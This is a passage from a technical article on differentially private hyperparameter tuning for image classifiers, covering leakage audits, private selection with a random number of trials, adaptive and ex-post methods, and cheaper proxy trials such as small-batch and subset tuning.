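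They tested three situations. In the first, the training images are ordinary and the search picks the model with the lowest validation loss. In the second, the attacker also controls the scoring, so that the search picks the model that shows the strongest trace of the extra example. In the third, the attacker controls the scoring and the training set is otherwise empty, so no other gradients get in the way. These are the results with the artificial example, using CIFAR-10 in the first two situations and the better of two ways of guessing:

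| ε of one run | Proven bound for the search | Ordinary search | Attacker controls scoring | Empty training set as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 0.84 | 1.03 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 3.59 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 2.36 |
| 4 | 6.79 | 2.13 | 1.99 | 4.68 |

In an ordinary search, the attacker learned less than the privacy guarantee for a single run allows. The attack was even less effective when the extra example was a real picture. Controlling the scores helped the attacker little. Xiang and colleagues say this is because each score comes from a private model and so can't depend much on one example.

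The lower bound of 4.68 in the last column is above 4, the ε of one run, so that ε is not a valid guarantee for the whole search. The excess is small, though, and finding it required an attacker with unrealistic powers.

Xiang and colleagues also studied an idealised version in which each training run is reduced to a single random number and the search picks the largest. This let them play the game ten million times and try much longer searches. With ε = 4 for one run, a sampling rate of 0.1 and an average of 1,000 trials, the attack showed that the search's true ε was at least 5.0. They also proved an upper bound of 8.6, down from 10.6. Composing 1,000 such runs would give about 550, so releasing only the winner of a random number of trials leaks far less than composition suggests.

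These results don't justify ignoring leakage from tuning, because a failed attack doesn't prove that a guarantee is safe. Xiang and colleagues say they don't know which scoring rule leaks the most, so the one they used in the idealised game may not be the worst. The experiments with real networks used only 5,000 training images and processed all of them at every step. The tests also don't match how most people tune, since most run a fixed grid and often publish the results of every trial. Every trial in the tests was private, so they can't show that a noise-free search is safe.

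In a test closer to everyday use, Pradhan and colleagues fine-tuned two large pre-trained networks on small subsets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 50 or 100 images per class. They tuned the batch size, the learning rate and, in private training, the clipping norm, using either the training images themselves or separate images from the same dataset. With separate images, the chosen settings could not reveal anything about the training images. They then used a membership inference attack to try to identify the training images from the final model's outputs.

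The attack did about equally well in both conditions, whether the models were trained without privacy, at ε = 8 or at ε = 1. Three of the statistical tests, all on models trained without privacy, showed more leakage after tuning on the training images, but none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that the proven bounds for private tuning are probably loose, but concede that failing to find leakage doesn't show there is none.

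The attacker in this test never saw the chosen settings, but hiding them offers little protection. Pradhan and colleagues show that an attacker can train models with different settings and choose the settings that produce outputs most like the target model's. Against models trained without differential privacy, this worked about as well as knowing the true settings.

The test also measured the attack's average success over thousands of ordinary photographs. The points exposed in Papernot and Steinke's example were outliers, so a few unusual scans could be at much greater risk than that average shows.

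## How can the search be made private, and at what price?

A search that releases only its best trial can have a much stronger privacy guarantee than composition gives, but only if the number of trials stays secret. With this technique, called private selection, the total ε is often between 1.5 and 3 times that of a single trial, and it grows slowly as the search gets longer.

### A random number of trials

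The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a list of settings in advance, for example 25 pairs of learning rate and clipping norm.
2. Draw the number of trials, k, from a known probability distribution.
3. For each trial, draw a setting at random from the list, with repeats allowed, and train with DP-SGD. Every trial has the same ε.
4. Release the model with the best score, along with its settings and its score. Keep everything else secret, including k.

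The earlier example, in which a scan makes training diverge half the time instead of 18.4% of the time, shows why k has to be random. Running a fixed ten trials raised ε to 10. If the search instead stops with probability 10% after each trial, it still runs ten trials on average, but it releases a diverged model in 9.1% of searches with the scan and 2.2% without it. That ratio of 4.1 corresponds to ε = 1.4.

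When the number of trials is random, a bad result can simply mean that the search was short. In this example, more than half of the searches that release a diverged model ran only one trial, and one trial can reveal no more than ε = 1 allows. The drawback is that the search releases a diverged model 9% of the time, compared with 0.1% when the number of trials is fixed.

The protection disappears if someone learns k, which a training log or a bill for GPU time could reveal. The practitioner also can't draw k = 1 and then redraw in the hope of a larger value, since this changes the distribution that the proof relies on.

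### Why the total is at most three times ε

*Private Selection from Private Candidates* (Liu and Talwar, 2018) proved the first general result of this kind. If every trial is ε-differentially private, with δ = 0, and the search stops with probability γ after each trial, the whole search is 3ε-differentially private. The number of trials follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/γ.

The proof is short. Take any outcome the search might release, and let p be the probability that a single trial produces it. Let p₁ be the probability that a trial does strictly better, and p₂ the probability that it does at least as well. Adding up over all possible values of k gives

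$$\Pr[\text{release}] = \frac{\gamma\, p}{\big(\gamma + (1-\gamma)p_1\big)\big(\gamma + (1-\gamma)p_2\big)} .$$

Removing one image changes p, p₁ and p₂ each by a factor of at most e^ε. The numerator and the two brackets can therefore each change by at most that factor, so the whole expression can change by a factor of at most e^{3ε}. This bound doesn't depend on γ, so in this setting it is the same for 1,000 expected trials as for ten.

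Xiang and colleagues constructed an example that comes very close to the limit. Each trial of its training algorithm has a poor, middling or good outcome. With a certain image in the data, the probabilities are 89.7%, 0.27% and 10%, respectively. Without the image, they are 72.7%, 0.1% and 27.2%. A single trial satisfies ε = 1, but in a search with 1,000 expected trials, the image makes a middling final result 19.4 (e^2.96) times as likely. The image makes middling trials more likely and also makes it less likely that a good trial replaces them. The researchers' attacks on actual searches suggest that real training with DP-SGD probably leaks much less.

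Liu and Talwar show that the privacy loss can be reduced to slightly more than 2ε if the analyst chooses a good enough score in advance and stops the search at the first trial that exceeds it. They also show that no useful method that works for every private algorithm can get much below 2ε.

Unfortunately, DP-SGD doesn't satisfy any guarantee with δ = 0, and their version for δ > 0 is expensive. If each trial has parameters (ε, δ₁), the search satisfies

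$$\Big(3\varepsilon + 3\sqrt{2\delta_1},\;\; \sqrt{2\delta_1}\,\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta_2} + \delta_2\Big),$$

where δ₂ is a small number that sets a hard limit on the length of the search. The square root does the damage. For a total δ of 10⁻⁵ and ten expected trials, each trial needs a δ₁ of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. A run with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has ε ≈ 13.6 at that δ₁, and tripling it gives 41. Composing ten trials gives about 35. This explains why Wei and colleagues got lower accuracy with this method than with composition when they ran only ten trials.

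### The Rényi bound and the choice of distribution

Papernot and Steinke removed most of this overhead by doing the analysis with Rényi divergence, which is how accountants measure DP-SGD in the first place. They also considered other distributions for k. One family, the truncated negative binomial, has a shape parameter θ > −1 and a parameter γ between 0 and 1:

$$\Pr[k] = \frac{(1-\gamma)^k}{\gamma^{-\theta}-1}\prod_{\ell=0}^{k-1}\frac{\ell+\theta}{\ell+1}, \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

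Its mean is θ(1−γ)/(γ(1−γ^θ)). (The paper writes η for θ, but η is the learning rate here.) Setting θ = 1 gives the geometric distribution. As θ approaches 0 it becomes the logarithmic distribution,

$$\Pr[k] = \frac{(1-\gamma)^k}{k\,\ln(1/\gamma)}, \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{1/\gamma-1}{\ln(1/\gamma)} .$$

For trials with δ = 0, the total is (2 + θ)ε. The geometric distribution (θ = 1) gives 3ε, the same as Liu and Talwar's result, and the logarithmic distribution (θ = 0) gives 2ε.

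For DP-SGD, write R(α) for the Rényi cost of one whole trial at order α, which is the number of steps times the cost per step. Let m be the mean number of trials. The search then has a cost at order α of

$$R(\alpha) + (1+\theta)\Big(1-\frac1\beta\Big)R(\beta) + \frac{(1+\theta)\ln(1/\gamma)}{\beta} + \frac{\ln m}{\alpha-1},$$

where β ≥ 1 is another order, which the accountant can choose freely to make the total as small as possible. The first term is the cost of the winning trial. The others are the price of selecting it, and they depend on the length of the search only through logarithms.

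The third distribution they studied is the Poisson distribution with mean m, Pr[k] = e^{−m}mᵏ/k!. It sometimes gives k = 0, in which case the search has to release something that doesn't depend on the data, such as an untrained network. With m = 10 this happens about once in 22,000 searches. The bound needs a second guarantee for each trial, with parameters (ε̂, δ̂), where e^{ε̂} ≤ 1 + 1/(α−1). The search then costs

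$$R(\alpha) + m\,\hat\delta + \frac{\ln m}{\alpha-1}.$$

At α = 4, the condition limits ε̂ to 0.29. A run with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ meets this limit only with a δ̂ of about 0.5, so ten expected trials add about 5 to the privacy bound and 100 would add about 50. δ̂ is much smaller when the trials are more private.

### From one run to a whole search

De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 setting with σ = 3, B = 4,096 and 2,468 steps has ε = 8 on 45,000 images. Its Rényi cost is 4.90 at α = 4, and roughly 1.2 times the order for small orders. Suppose a search runs ten such trials on average, with the logarithmic distribution. A mean of 10 requires γ = 0.027. With α = 4 and β = 1.7, the four terms of the bound are

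$$4.90 + 0.84 + 2.13 + 0.77 = 8.64 ,$$

and converting to an ordinary guarantee at δ = 10⁻⁵ adds 3.09. The search therefore has ε ≈ 11.7. With 100 expected trials, it has about 14.

The table repeats the calculation for the other distributions and for trials with ε = 1. The last column gives the chance that at least one trial uses a good setting, assuming that one setting in five is good, because a strong privacy guarantee is no use if the search seldom finds a good setting. The rows for a fixed number of trials use composition.

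| Distribution of k | Mean | Total if each trial has ε = 1 | Total if each trial has ε = 8 | Chance of trying a good setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 10 | 1.8 | 12 | 58% |
| Geometric | 10 | 2.1 | 13 | 71% |
| Poisson | 10 | 1.9 | 14 | 86% |
| Fixed | 10 | 3.6 | 35 | 89% |
| Logarithmic | 100 | 2.1 | 14 | 75% |
| Geometric | 100 | 2.7 | 16 | 96% |
| Poisson | 100 | 6.3 | 58 | over 99% |
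| Fixed | 100 | 14 | about 200 | over 99% |

The logarithmic distribution has the lowest ε in every comparison but is the least likely to find good settings. For ten trials at ε = 1, the Poisson distribution looks like the best choice, since it raises ε hardly more than the logarithmic distribution does and misses good settings much less often. For 100 trials, the geometric distribution is much better than the Poisson.

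Papernot and Steinke reached a similar conclusion by experiment. Using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they tuned a small convolutional network's learning rate between 0.025 and 1, and repeated the search 500 times for each distribution. The Poisson distribution gave the best accuracy for a given total ε. They recommend it when there is little budget for the search, and a truncated negative binomial with θ = 0.5 when there is more. They add that the differences are fairly small, so the choice is unlikely to be critical.

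### What a fixed total does to accuracy

The hospital usually cares about the total, because that is what it promises its patients. If the whole search has to stay within ε = 8, each trial needs a smaller ε, and so more noise. With the logarithmic distribution and the same batch size and number of steps, σ has to rise from 3 to about 4.3 for ten expected trials and to about 5 for 100.

De and colleagues' results for WRN-16-4 allow a rough estimate of the accuracy lost. They rise by about 7.5 points for each doubling of ε, up to 79.5% at ε = 8. Interpolating between them gives:

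| Distribution of k | ε per trial, mean 10 | Accuracy | ε per trial, mean 100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 5.2 | 75% | 4.3 | 73% |
| Geometric | 4.4 | 73% | 3.4 | 70% |
| Poisson | 4.5 | 73% | 1.2 | 59% |
| Fixed, with composition | 2.1 | 65% | 0.6 | below 57% |

These accuracies assume that the search finds settings as good as De and colleagues' own, so a real search would do somewhat worse. With ten trials, private selection loses roughly 5 to 7 points of accuracy, compared with about 15 for composition. Most of the loss comes from searching at all, since going from 10 to 100 expected trials lowers accuracy by only another 2 or 3 points with the logarithmic or geometric distribution.

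Whether a private search is worthwhile depends on how good the practitioner's first guess would be. Two groups that trained this network with plain DP-SGD got results 8 to 10 points apart at equal privacy budgets. If a guess is likely to fall that far below the best settings, a private search that lowers accuracy by 6 points should still give a better result. Copying published settings and using the whole budget on one run is better if those settings are likely to be within 3 or 4 points of the best.

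### Searches that are too short or too long

A mean of ten trials says little about how long a particular search will take. With the logarithmic distribution, k is 1 in 27% of searches and at most 4 in more than half of them, but it is above 50 in about 3%. At 2,000 gradients a second, one run of WRN-16-4 at ε = 8 with 16 copies of each image takes about 22 hours. The search would then last nine days on average on one GPU, with a 3% chance of more than six weeks. With a mean of 100, the median is only 15 trials, and one search in 20 needs more than 500. (Running the trials on a subset of the images would make the long ones more bearable.)

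Very short searches are the more serious problem. A practitioner who draws k = 1 trains with one random setting from the list but still has to report the ε for the whole search. Papernot and Steinke note that a single trial is the most likely outcome when θ ≤ 1, and say this was an obstacle in their own experiments. The Poisson distribution is much more predictable. With a mean of 10, it gives between 5 and 15 trials 92% of the time.

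Because the draws are random, the list of settings also matters more than in a grid search. Adding 25 bad settings to a list of 25 halves the chance that each trial uses a good one. Sensible ranges taken from published work on similar tasks therefore reduce the privacy budget and compute the search needs, and borrowing them uses neither.

### Letting the search adapt

These bounds assume that every trial draws its setting from the same distribution, so someone who has seen learning rates above 8 diverge three times has to keep trying them. Adaptive methods such as Bayesian optimisation avoid this waste, but composition was the only way to account for their privacy loss until *DP-HyPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) extended private selection to cover them.

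Their framework lets the search change the probability of each setting after every trial, as long as it never goes above U times or below L times its original value. In the version they tested, it works like this:

1. Draw k from a truncated negative binomial distribution, and start with equal probabilities for all settings.
2. Run a trial and record its score.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the scores so far. This is a statistical model that predicts the score of every setting, including those not yet tried, and says how uncertain each prediction is.
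4. Give more probability to settings with a high predicted score or a high uncertainty.
5. Adjust the probabilities to the nearest ones that respect U and L, and go back to step 2 until there have been k trials.
6. Release the best trial.

The limits are needed because one image can change the scores, and through them every later choice. For trials with δ = 0, the total is

$$(2+\theta)\Big(\varepsilon + \ln\frac{U}{L}\Big).$$

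In the Rényi version, adapting the probabilities adds (α/(α−1) + 1 + θ) ln(U/L) to the privacy loss at order α. When U = L = 1, the probabilities can't change, and both formulas reduce to Papernot and Steinke's.

Wang and colleagues used U = 2 and L = 0.75 for their image experiments, which limits how much the search can adapt. Every setting keeps at least three quarters of its original probability, so even if the search identifies the best fifth of the settings perfectly, the chance that a trial uses one of them rises only from 20% to 40%.

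Doubling the number of random trials has a comparable effect. For the run with ε = 8 and a geometrically distributed number of trials with mean 10, adapting within these limits adds about 3.2 to the total ε, while going from 10 to 20 expected trials adds about 1.2. Adapting therefore makes most sense when compute is more limited than the privacy budget.

Adaptive search produced small gains in the experiments. On MNIST, with a total ε of 15, the search covered 320 combinations of learning rate and clipping norm. Adaptive search needed more noise in each trial to stay within the same total (σ = 0.71 instead of 0.64), but it still improved accuracy by 0.2 or 0.3 points, for example from 94.3% to 94.6%. With fewer than eight trials it did slightly worse, because the trials still had the extra noise and there were few earlier results to guide the search.

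Both image experiments were simulations. For MNIST, Wang and colleagues trained five networks for each combination, stored the average accuracy, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points each time the search evaluated a combination. Real runs vary far less, and so much noise probably favours a method that tries good regions repeatedly. For CIFAR-10, they fitted a smooth surface to 50 runs at each noise level and searched 2,500 combinations on that surface. The adaptive search won consistently at a total of ε = 12, by the largest margin at around ten trials. A fitted surface is likely to be easier to model with a Gaussian process than real results.

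### An optimiser with fewer settings

Another way to save privacy is to make the search smaller. Mohapatra, Sasy and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Adaptive Optimizers for Honest Private Hyperparameter Selection*, argue that comparisons between optimisers are misleading if they leave out the privacy lost to tuning. Well-tuned DP-SGD may be slightly more accurate than DP-Adam, the private version of Adam, but it needs a much larger search.

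They first looked for default settings for DP-Adam on four datasets, two of which consist of images of digits. They used two simple models, logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. The defaults from ordinary training, including a learning rate of 0.001, were close to the best in every case. That left only the clipping norm to tune, and they tried four values for it. For DP-SGD, they combined the same four values with ten learning rates, which gave 40 candidates. Adding momentum raised the number to 280.

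The best accuracies were almost the same for all three optimisers. The total ε was not:

| Dataset (logistic regression) | DP-SGD, 40 candidates | DP-Adam, 4 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.01 | 1.14 |
| Adult (census records) | 5.01 | 1.91 |
| Gisette (two easily confused digits) | 26.40 | 10.76 |
| ENRON (emails) | 30.86 | 12.80 |

The table compares accounting methods as well as optimisers, since Mohapatra and colleagues used composition for DP-Adam and Liu and Talwar's bound for DP-SGD. They showed that composition was better for short searches, because Liu and Talwar's bound raised ε about fivefold or more even for a single candidate. In one set-up, composition allowed 14 candidates on 5,000 examples, or 175 on 100,000, before it raised ε as much.

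The later Rényi bound removes most of this privacy gap. When each trial has ε = 1, composing four gives a total ε of 2.1, and a random search with 40 expected trials gives 2.0 with the logarithmic distribution or 2.5 with the geometric one. When each trial has ε = 8, composing four gives 19 and the random search gives 13 to 15. DP-Adam still needs only a tenth as many runs, and it could also use private selection.

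Their other comparison doesn't depend on the older bound. They gave DP-Adam and DP-SGD the same budget and four trials each. For DP-SGD, they removed the learning rates they already knew to be poor, drew four candidates at random from the rest, and repeated the draw 100 times. DP-Adam did better on average. Someone with a new dataset and a small budget is in this position, and an optimiser with good defaults gives them an advantage.

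It is less certain that this carries over to deep image networks, since these models were very simple, though Chooi and colleagues' best learning rates for private AdamW on CIFAR-10, 0.0015 and 0.002, are close to the default. Mohapatra and colleagues also tested a simpler variant of DP-Adam. When noise dominates the gradients, Adam's divisor settles at about σC/B, which anyone can calculate in advance. Using that constant from the start matched DP-Adam without tracking gradient sizes.

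### A guarantee computed afterwards

All these methods require choosing a single ε before the search begins and using it for every trial. But people often start from the accuracy they need and want to know the smallest ε that achieves it. One approach is to train at a small ε and keep doubling it until the model is accurate enough. The failed attempts add to the total privacy loss, and the last doubling may overshoot, so the total ε can reach four times the smallest value that would have worked.

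Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*, make ε one of the settings to search over. Each candidate i has its own learning rate, clipping norm and so on, and its own budget εᵢ. The search works as follows:

1. Draw one random whole number k ≥ 0 for the whole search, with probability proportional to e^{−ε′k}, where ε′ is a small extra budget.
2. Train each candidate with probability e^{−εᵢk}, and otherwise skip it. Candidates with a large εᵢ are therefore skipped more often.
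3. Release the best of the trained models. To find the cheapest model that is accurate enough, define "best" as the one with the lowest εᵢ among those that reach the target.

If candidate i wins and the candidates have δ = 0, the bound on the privacy loss is 2εᵢ + ε′. Suppose the candidates have budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and ε′ is 0.5. If the model with εᵢ = 2 wins, the bound is 4.5, even if the search also trained and scored the model with a budget of 8.

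The losing candidates add nothing to the search's privacy loss. The proof compares the search on one dataset at a given k with the search on the neighbouring dataset at k + 1. Changing one image can make a losing candidate j up to e^{εⱼ} times as likely to beat the winner, but raising k by 1 divides the chance that the search trains j by e^{εⱼ}, so the two effects cancel. The remaining privacy loss is εᵢ from the winner's own output, another εᵢ from its lower chance of being trained, and ε′ from the shift in k.

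This is a different kind of promise from an ordinary guarantee. Ordinary differential privacy fixes one ε before anyone touches the data, and it holds for every possible outcome. In an ex-post guarantee, ε depends on the outcome:

$$\Pr[A(D) = o] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon(o)}\,\Pr[A(D') = o] \quad \text{for every outcome } o .$$

After using the search above, a hospital can tell its patients that the privacy loss for the released model was 4.5. Before the search, it can promise only the worst case, which is 2 × 8 + 0.5 = 16.5. To promise a total of 8 in advance, it must leave out every candidate with a budget above 3.75.

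The saving is still useful if the hospital plans further analyses of the same scans. Ghazi and colleagues describe a filter that starts with a fixed privacy budget and subtracts only the privacy loss each analysis actually incurred. It allows the next analysis only if its worst-case loss fits within the remaining budget. The whole sequence then has an ordinary privacy guarantee, fixed in advance.

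Keeping the total privacy loss close to 2εᵢ takes a lot of compute. A large k makes the search skip almost everything, so the list has to contain many copies of each candidate. Suppose that one trial in five of some candidate gives a good model, and the practitioner wants a 90% chance of ending up with a model at least that good. By the theorem, 300 copies are enough if ε′ equals εᵢ, but the total privacy loss is then 3εᵢ. Reducing it to 2.5εᵢ raises the sufficient number to about 6,000. The search skips some of these copies, and fewer might be enough in practice, but the number of runs is still clearly large.

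For DP-SGD, "at most a doubling" is also only approximate, because the Rényi version has extra terms that grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates, much like those in Papernot and Steinke's bound. A search that finds nothing also incurs some privacy loss. It is not known whether these terms can be removed.

In their tests, the search looked for the smallest ε between 0.1 and 1 that met a given target, over 162 combinations of learning rate, epochs, batch size and clipping norm. On MNIST it used an average ε of 0.32, compared with 0.38 for repeated doubling combined with Papernot and Steinke's method. On Gisette the figures were 0.23 and 0.54. However, the accuracy targets were very low, at 60% for MNIST and 40% for Gisette. Guessing would do better than 40% on Gisette, which has two classes. A hospital would set a much higher target, and the search would have to choose among candidates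 with much larger budgets, where the privacy lost to doubling matters more.

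## Can cheap trials replace full ones?

A trial can produce a poor model and still be useful, as long as it ranks the candidate settings as full runs would or finds a setting that a known rule can convert for the full run. People have therefore tried trials with smaller batches, fewer images, a smaller privacy budget or a narrower network. All of these save compute, and some also save privacy budget.

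### Shrinking the batch and the noise together

If σ and B both fall by a factor of 128 while C, the learning rate and the number of steps stay the same, σ/B doesn't change, so the privacy noise in each update doesn't change either. The expected average clipped gradient also stays the same, because each image's gradient is clipped separately. Only the sampling noise grows, so the weights should follow a similar path with 1/128 of the gradient computations.

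*TAN Without a Burn* (Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles, 2022) tested this on ImageNet, starting from De and colleagues' recipe with B = 16,384, σ = 2.5 and about 72,000 steps. A full run took four days on 32 A100 GPUs. With B = 128 and σ = 0.02, a run took less than a day on one A100.

They used the small runs to search over the learning rate, momentum, weight averaging and data augmentation. The same settings worked best at batch sizes of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024: a learning rate of 8, no momentum, a shorter running average of the weights, and eight mildly altered copies of each image. At a batch size of 128, the changes together raised accuracy by 5.2 points. One full run with these settings then reached 36.1%, 5.9 points above their reproduction of De and colleagues' result.

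Next they searched for a better number of steps. They kept σ at 2.5 and varied B with T so that q√T, and therefore ε, stayed almost constant. They also made η inversely proportional to T, which leaves the same amount of noise in each weight at the end of the run. These trials used 1/64 of the full batch size and 1/64 of the full noise, without augmentation.

| Steps T | Batch size in the trial | η | Change in accuracy |
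|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 756 | 64 | −6.2 |
| 18,000 | 512 | 32 | +1.3 |
| 72,000 | 256 | 8 | baseline |
| 288,000 | 128 | 2 | −1.9 |

A full run with 18,000 steps and batches of 32,768 reached the record accuracy of 39.2% at ε = 8, using half as many gradients as the run with 72,000 steps. The trials led to the right setting, but the actual gain of 3.1 points was more than twice what they had suggested.

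The ranking from small trials also held in full runs for a choice of network design. Sander and colleagues trained WRN-16-4 on CIFAR-10 with normalisation either before or after the activation (the step that zeroes negative values). Normalising after the activation worked better both in full runs and in trials at an eighth of the batch size.

With σ/B and the number of steps T fixed, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was nearly the same for all batch sizes, but accuracy on ImageNet fell steadily as the batch grew. A small-batch trial on ImageNet therefore slightly overestimates the full run's accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that large batches help private training by reducing sampling noise, at least when the number of steps is fixed. Large batches seem to help mainly by allowing a larger σ for the same σ/B, which lowers ε.

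The small trials themselves have no meaningful privacy. For σ above about 2, Sander and colleagues give a convenient approximation,

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{x^2}{2} + x\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}, \qquad x = \frac{q\sqrt{T}}{\sigma},$$

which gives 8.2 for their run at 36.1%, compared with 7.97 from the accountant. Below σ = 2, the true ε climbs far above this formula. At σ = 0.02, one image can shift the gradient sum by about 50 times the standard deviation of the noise, so an attacker who sees the gradients can hardly miss it.

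Sander and colleagues did not count the privacy loss from the search, which is common practice. They suggest tuning on a similar public dataset where one exists, and concede that their method can't be used on data too sensitive to train on without privacy. A hospital planning a private run of 2,500 steps with B = 4,096 and σ = 3 could run trials of the same length on public scans with B = 128 and σ = 0.094. Twenty such trials would require 6.4 million gradients, fewer than the 10.2 million in the private run.

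### Tuning on a random tenth of the images

When no suitable public images exist, the search has to use private ones, but it doesn't have to use all of them. Koskela and Kulkarni, in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, propose this procedure:

1. Put each private image into a tuning set with probability s, for example 10%.
2. Run a private search on the tuning set, with a random number of trials, and release only the best one.
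3. Multiply the winning learning rate by N/m, where m is the size of the tuning set.
4. Train the final model with DP-SGD, either on the remaining images or on all of them.

The clipping norm, σ, the sampling rate and the number of steps stay the same between the trial and the final run, so the batch size grows with the dataset. If a trial on 5,000 images works best with η = 0.2 and batches of 128, the final run on 50,000 images uses η = 2 and batches of 1,280. Since η and the batch size grow by the same factor, the final run leaves as much noise in each weight as the trial did.

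Keeping the batch size fixed while shrinking the training set would be a mistake, because it raises ε. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Sander and colleagues with a batch size of 4,096, cutting the training set from 50,000 images to 5,000 raised ε from 7.1 to 150.

The tuning set saves privacy because each image has only a 10% chance of influencing the search at all. In the simplest version of this result, a search that is ε-differentially private for the tuning set satisfies

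$$\varepsilon' = \ln\!\big(1 + s\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\big)$$

for the whole dataset. With s = 0.1, a search at ε = 1 costs only 0.16, and one at ε = 2 costs 0.49. A search at ε = 8 still costs 5.7, so the saving is much smaller for the weak guarantees that most image results use.

If the final model trains only on the remaining images, no image is used in both the search and the final run. Koskela and Kulkarni prove a Rényi bound for this case. It approaches the privacy loss of the final run alone as s goes to 0, and that of the search alone as s goes to 1. But with 45 expected trials and a small tuning set, the simpler analysis gives a lower ε, even though it lets the final model train on all the images. They take this as a sign that their own bound could be tightened.

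The compute saving is easy to work out. Let M be the expected number of trials. A search on all the images processes M datasets' worth of images per epoch. The new method processes sM for the search and at most one more for the final model, so the saving is a factor of

$$\frac{M}{sM+1}.$$

For s = 0.1, this ratio is 6 with 15 trials and about 8 with 45, and it cannot exceed 10. This is close to the measured result on CIFAR-10, where searching on the full dataset took 6.06 times as long.

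Koskela and Kulkarni tested the method on CIFAR-10, MNIST, pictures of clothing and film reviews, with ten runs for each result. For CIFAR-10, they trained only the last layer of a small ResNet pretrained on CIFAR-100. At the same total ε, tuning on a tenth of the data gave better accuracy than using Papernot and Steinke's search on all of it. The privacy accounting assumes the test images are public, because the search uses them to score the trials.

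Koskela and Kulkarni also made it possible to tune settings that affect ε. The private selection theorems require one privacy bound that holds for all trials, but different values of q and T would normally give different bounds. They therefore choose a target ε and compute the smallest σ that meets it for each pair of q and T. The resulting runs still have slightly different Rényi DP bounds, so at each order α they use the largest bound for every trial.

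The rule for scaling the learning rate η applies to plain DP-SGD. With Adam, leaving η unchanged worked better, which fits the theory that Adam's best learning rate doesn't depend on the noise. Nobody has yet derived a rule for momentum.

Subset tuning may also fail when there are many classes. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2024) tried it with half of ImageNet in *A New Linear Scaling Rule for Private Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization*. Two learning rates that gave very different accuracies on the full dataset both overfitted on the half, and which one overfitted less didn't predict which was better on the full dataset. Smaller learning rates, weight decay and shorter training didn't fix this.

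They also compared two ways of reducing ε from 1 to 0.7 on ImageNet. Adding more noise lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, while training on fewer images lowered it by 45.7 points. They suspect that the right scaling depends on the number of classes. Unlike Koskela and Kulkarni, they used every image in every batch and momentum of 0.9, so this is not a direct test of the N/m rule. But it is a reason to be cautious about the rule when there are hundreds of classes.

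### Spending less privacy on each trial

The results on ImageNet suggest keeping all the images and adding noise instead. Panda and colleagues built their method on this. They combine the learning rate and the number of steps into one quantity, r = ηT, because they found that settings with the same product perform similarly. They then assume that the best r grows linearly with ε:

1. Run three trials at ε = 0.1 with random values of r, and keep the best.
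2. Do the same at ε = 0.2.
3. Draw a straight line through the two points and read off r for the final run, at ε = 0.88.
4. Choose η and T with that product, and train the final model.

The seven ε values add up to 1.78, but the whole procedure has ε = 1 because composition adds the squares of the μ parameters. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the six trials contribute about a fifth of the total μ².

Panda and colleagues motivate the linear rule with a proof for bowl-shaped error functions, which neural networks don't have. The analysis by Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues supports the rule better. In that analysis, the best η for DP-SGD is proportional to εN/T, so the best ηT is proportional to εN. Subset tuning relies on the same relation but varies N, whereas Panda and colleagues vary ε.

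De and colleagues' published settings fit the rule only roughly. As ε rises from 1 to 8, their best ηT rises 5.6-fold when training from scratch on CIFAR-10 and 4.4-fold when fine-tuning after CIFAR-100. A line through two trials at very small ε could therefore overshoot badly at ε = 8. Extrapolating is safer at ε = 1, where Panda and colleagues ran most of their tests.

The table shows their accuracies at a total ε of 1, averaged over five repetitions. "Random" is one run that uses the whole budget with randomly drawn settings. The grid search took about 100 trials, and its ε covers only the winning run.

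| Dataset | Random | Linear rule | Grid search, not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no photographs in pre-training | 44.0% | 62.6% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.4% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet | 81.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% |

All three experiments trained only a last layer on features from a fixed network. For CIFAR-10, that network was pretrained on images generated by random processes. The other two networks were pretrained on large public collections, and in those experiments the rule came within 2 points of the grid search. The 5.4-point loss on CIFAR-10 is a more useful warning for people without good public images. Random settings are also a weak baseline, and a single run with published defaults would be a harder test.

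In the CIFAR-10 set-up that Koskela and Kulkarni used, the linear rule reached 70.5% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 67% for subset tuning and 66% for Papernot and Steinke's search. Panda and colleagues used a tighter privacy accountant, which explains part of the difference. The other two methods can't simply switch to that accountant, because their proofs work only with Rényi privacy bounds.

The search needs 7 runs instead of the grid's 100. If many GPUs are available, the search takes longer to finish than the grid, because its final run has to wait for the trials.

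The method fails when the trials have too little budget to learn anything. On ImageNet it matched or beat earlier work only for a total ε above 0.5. How the budget is split matters little on easy tasks. With a strong pre-trained network on CIFAR-10, every split that Panda and colleagues tried gave between 98.8% and 98.9% accuracy. But that network already exceeded 98% at ε = 0.1, so it needed little tuning.

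On CIFAR-100, searching over the product ηTBC instead of ηT lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 87.9% and made it vary more between runs. The paper recommends fixing C at 1 and using the full dataset as the batch.

The stated privacy total is also incomplete because the algorithm, as written, picks the best trial by its accuracy on the training images, and the total doesn't include this use of them. Adding noise to the scores would fix this with little additional privacy loss, as it does for validation images. With 50,000 images, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points to each accuracy would give all six scores together a μ of about 0.024, compared with 0.27 for the whole procedure.

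### Tuning a narrow network and training a wide one

Each trial on a large network takes a lot of compute, so it would help to tune a small network and reuse its learning rate on the large one. In non-private training, maximal update parametrisation (μP) makes this possible for networks of different widths. It sets each layer's learning rate and the size of its starting weights so that one training step changes the layer's outputs by about the same amount at any width. The best base learning rate then hardly changes as the network gets wider.

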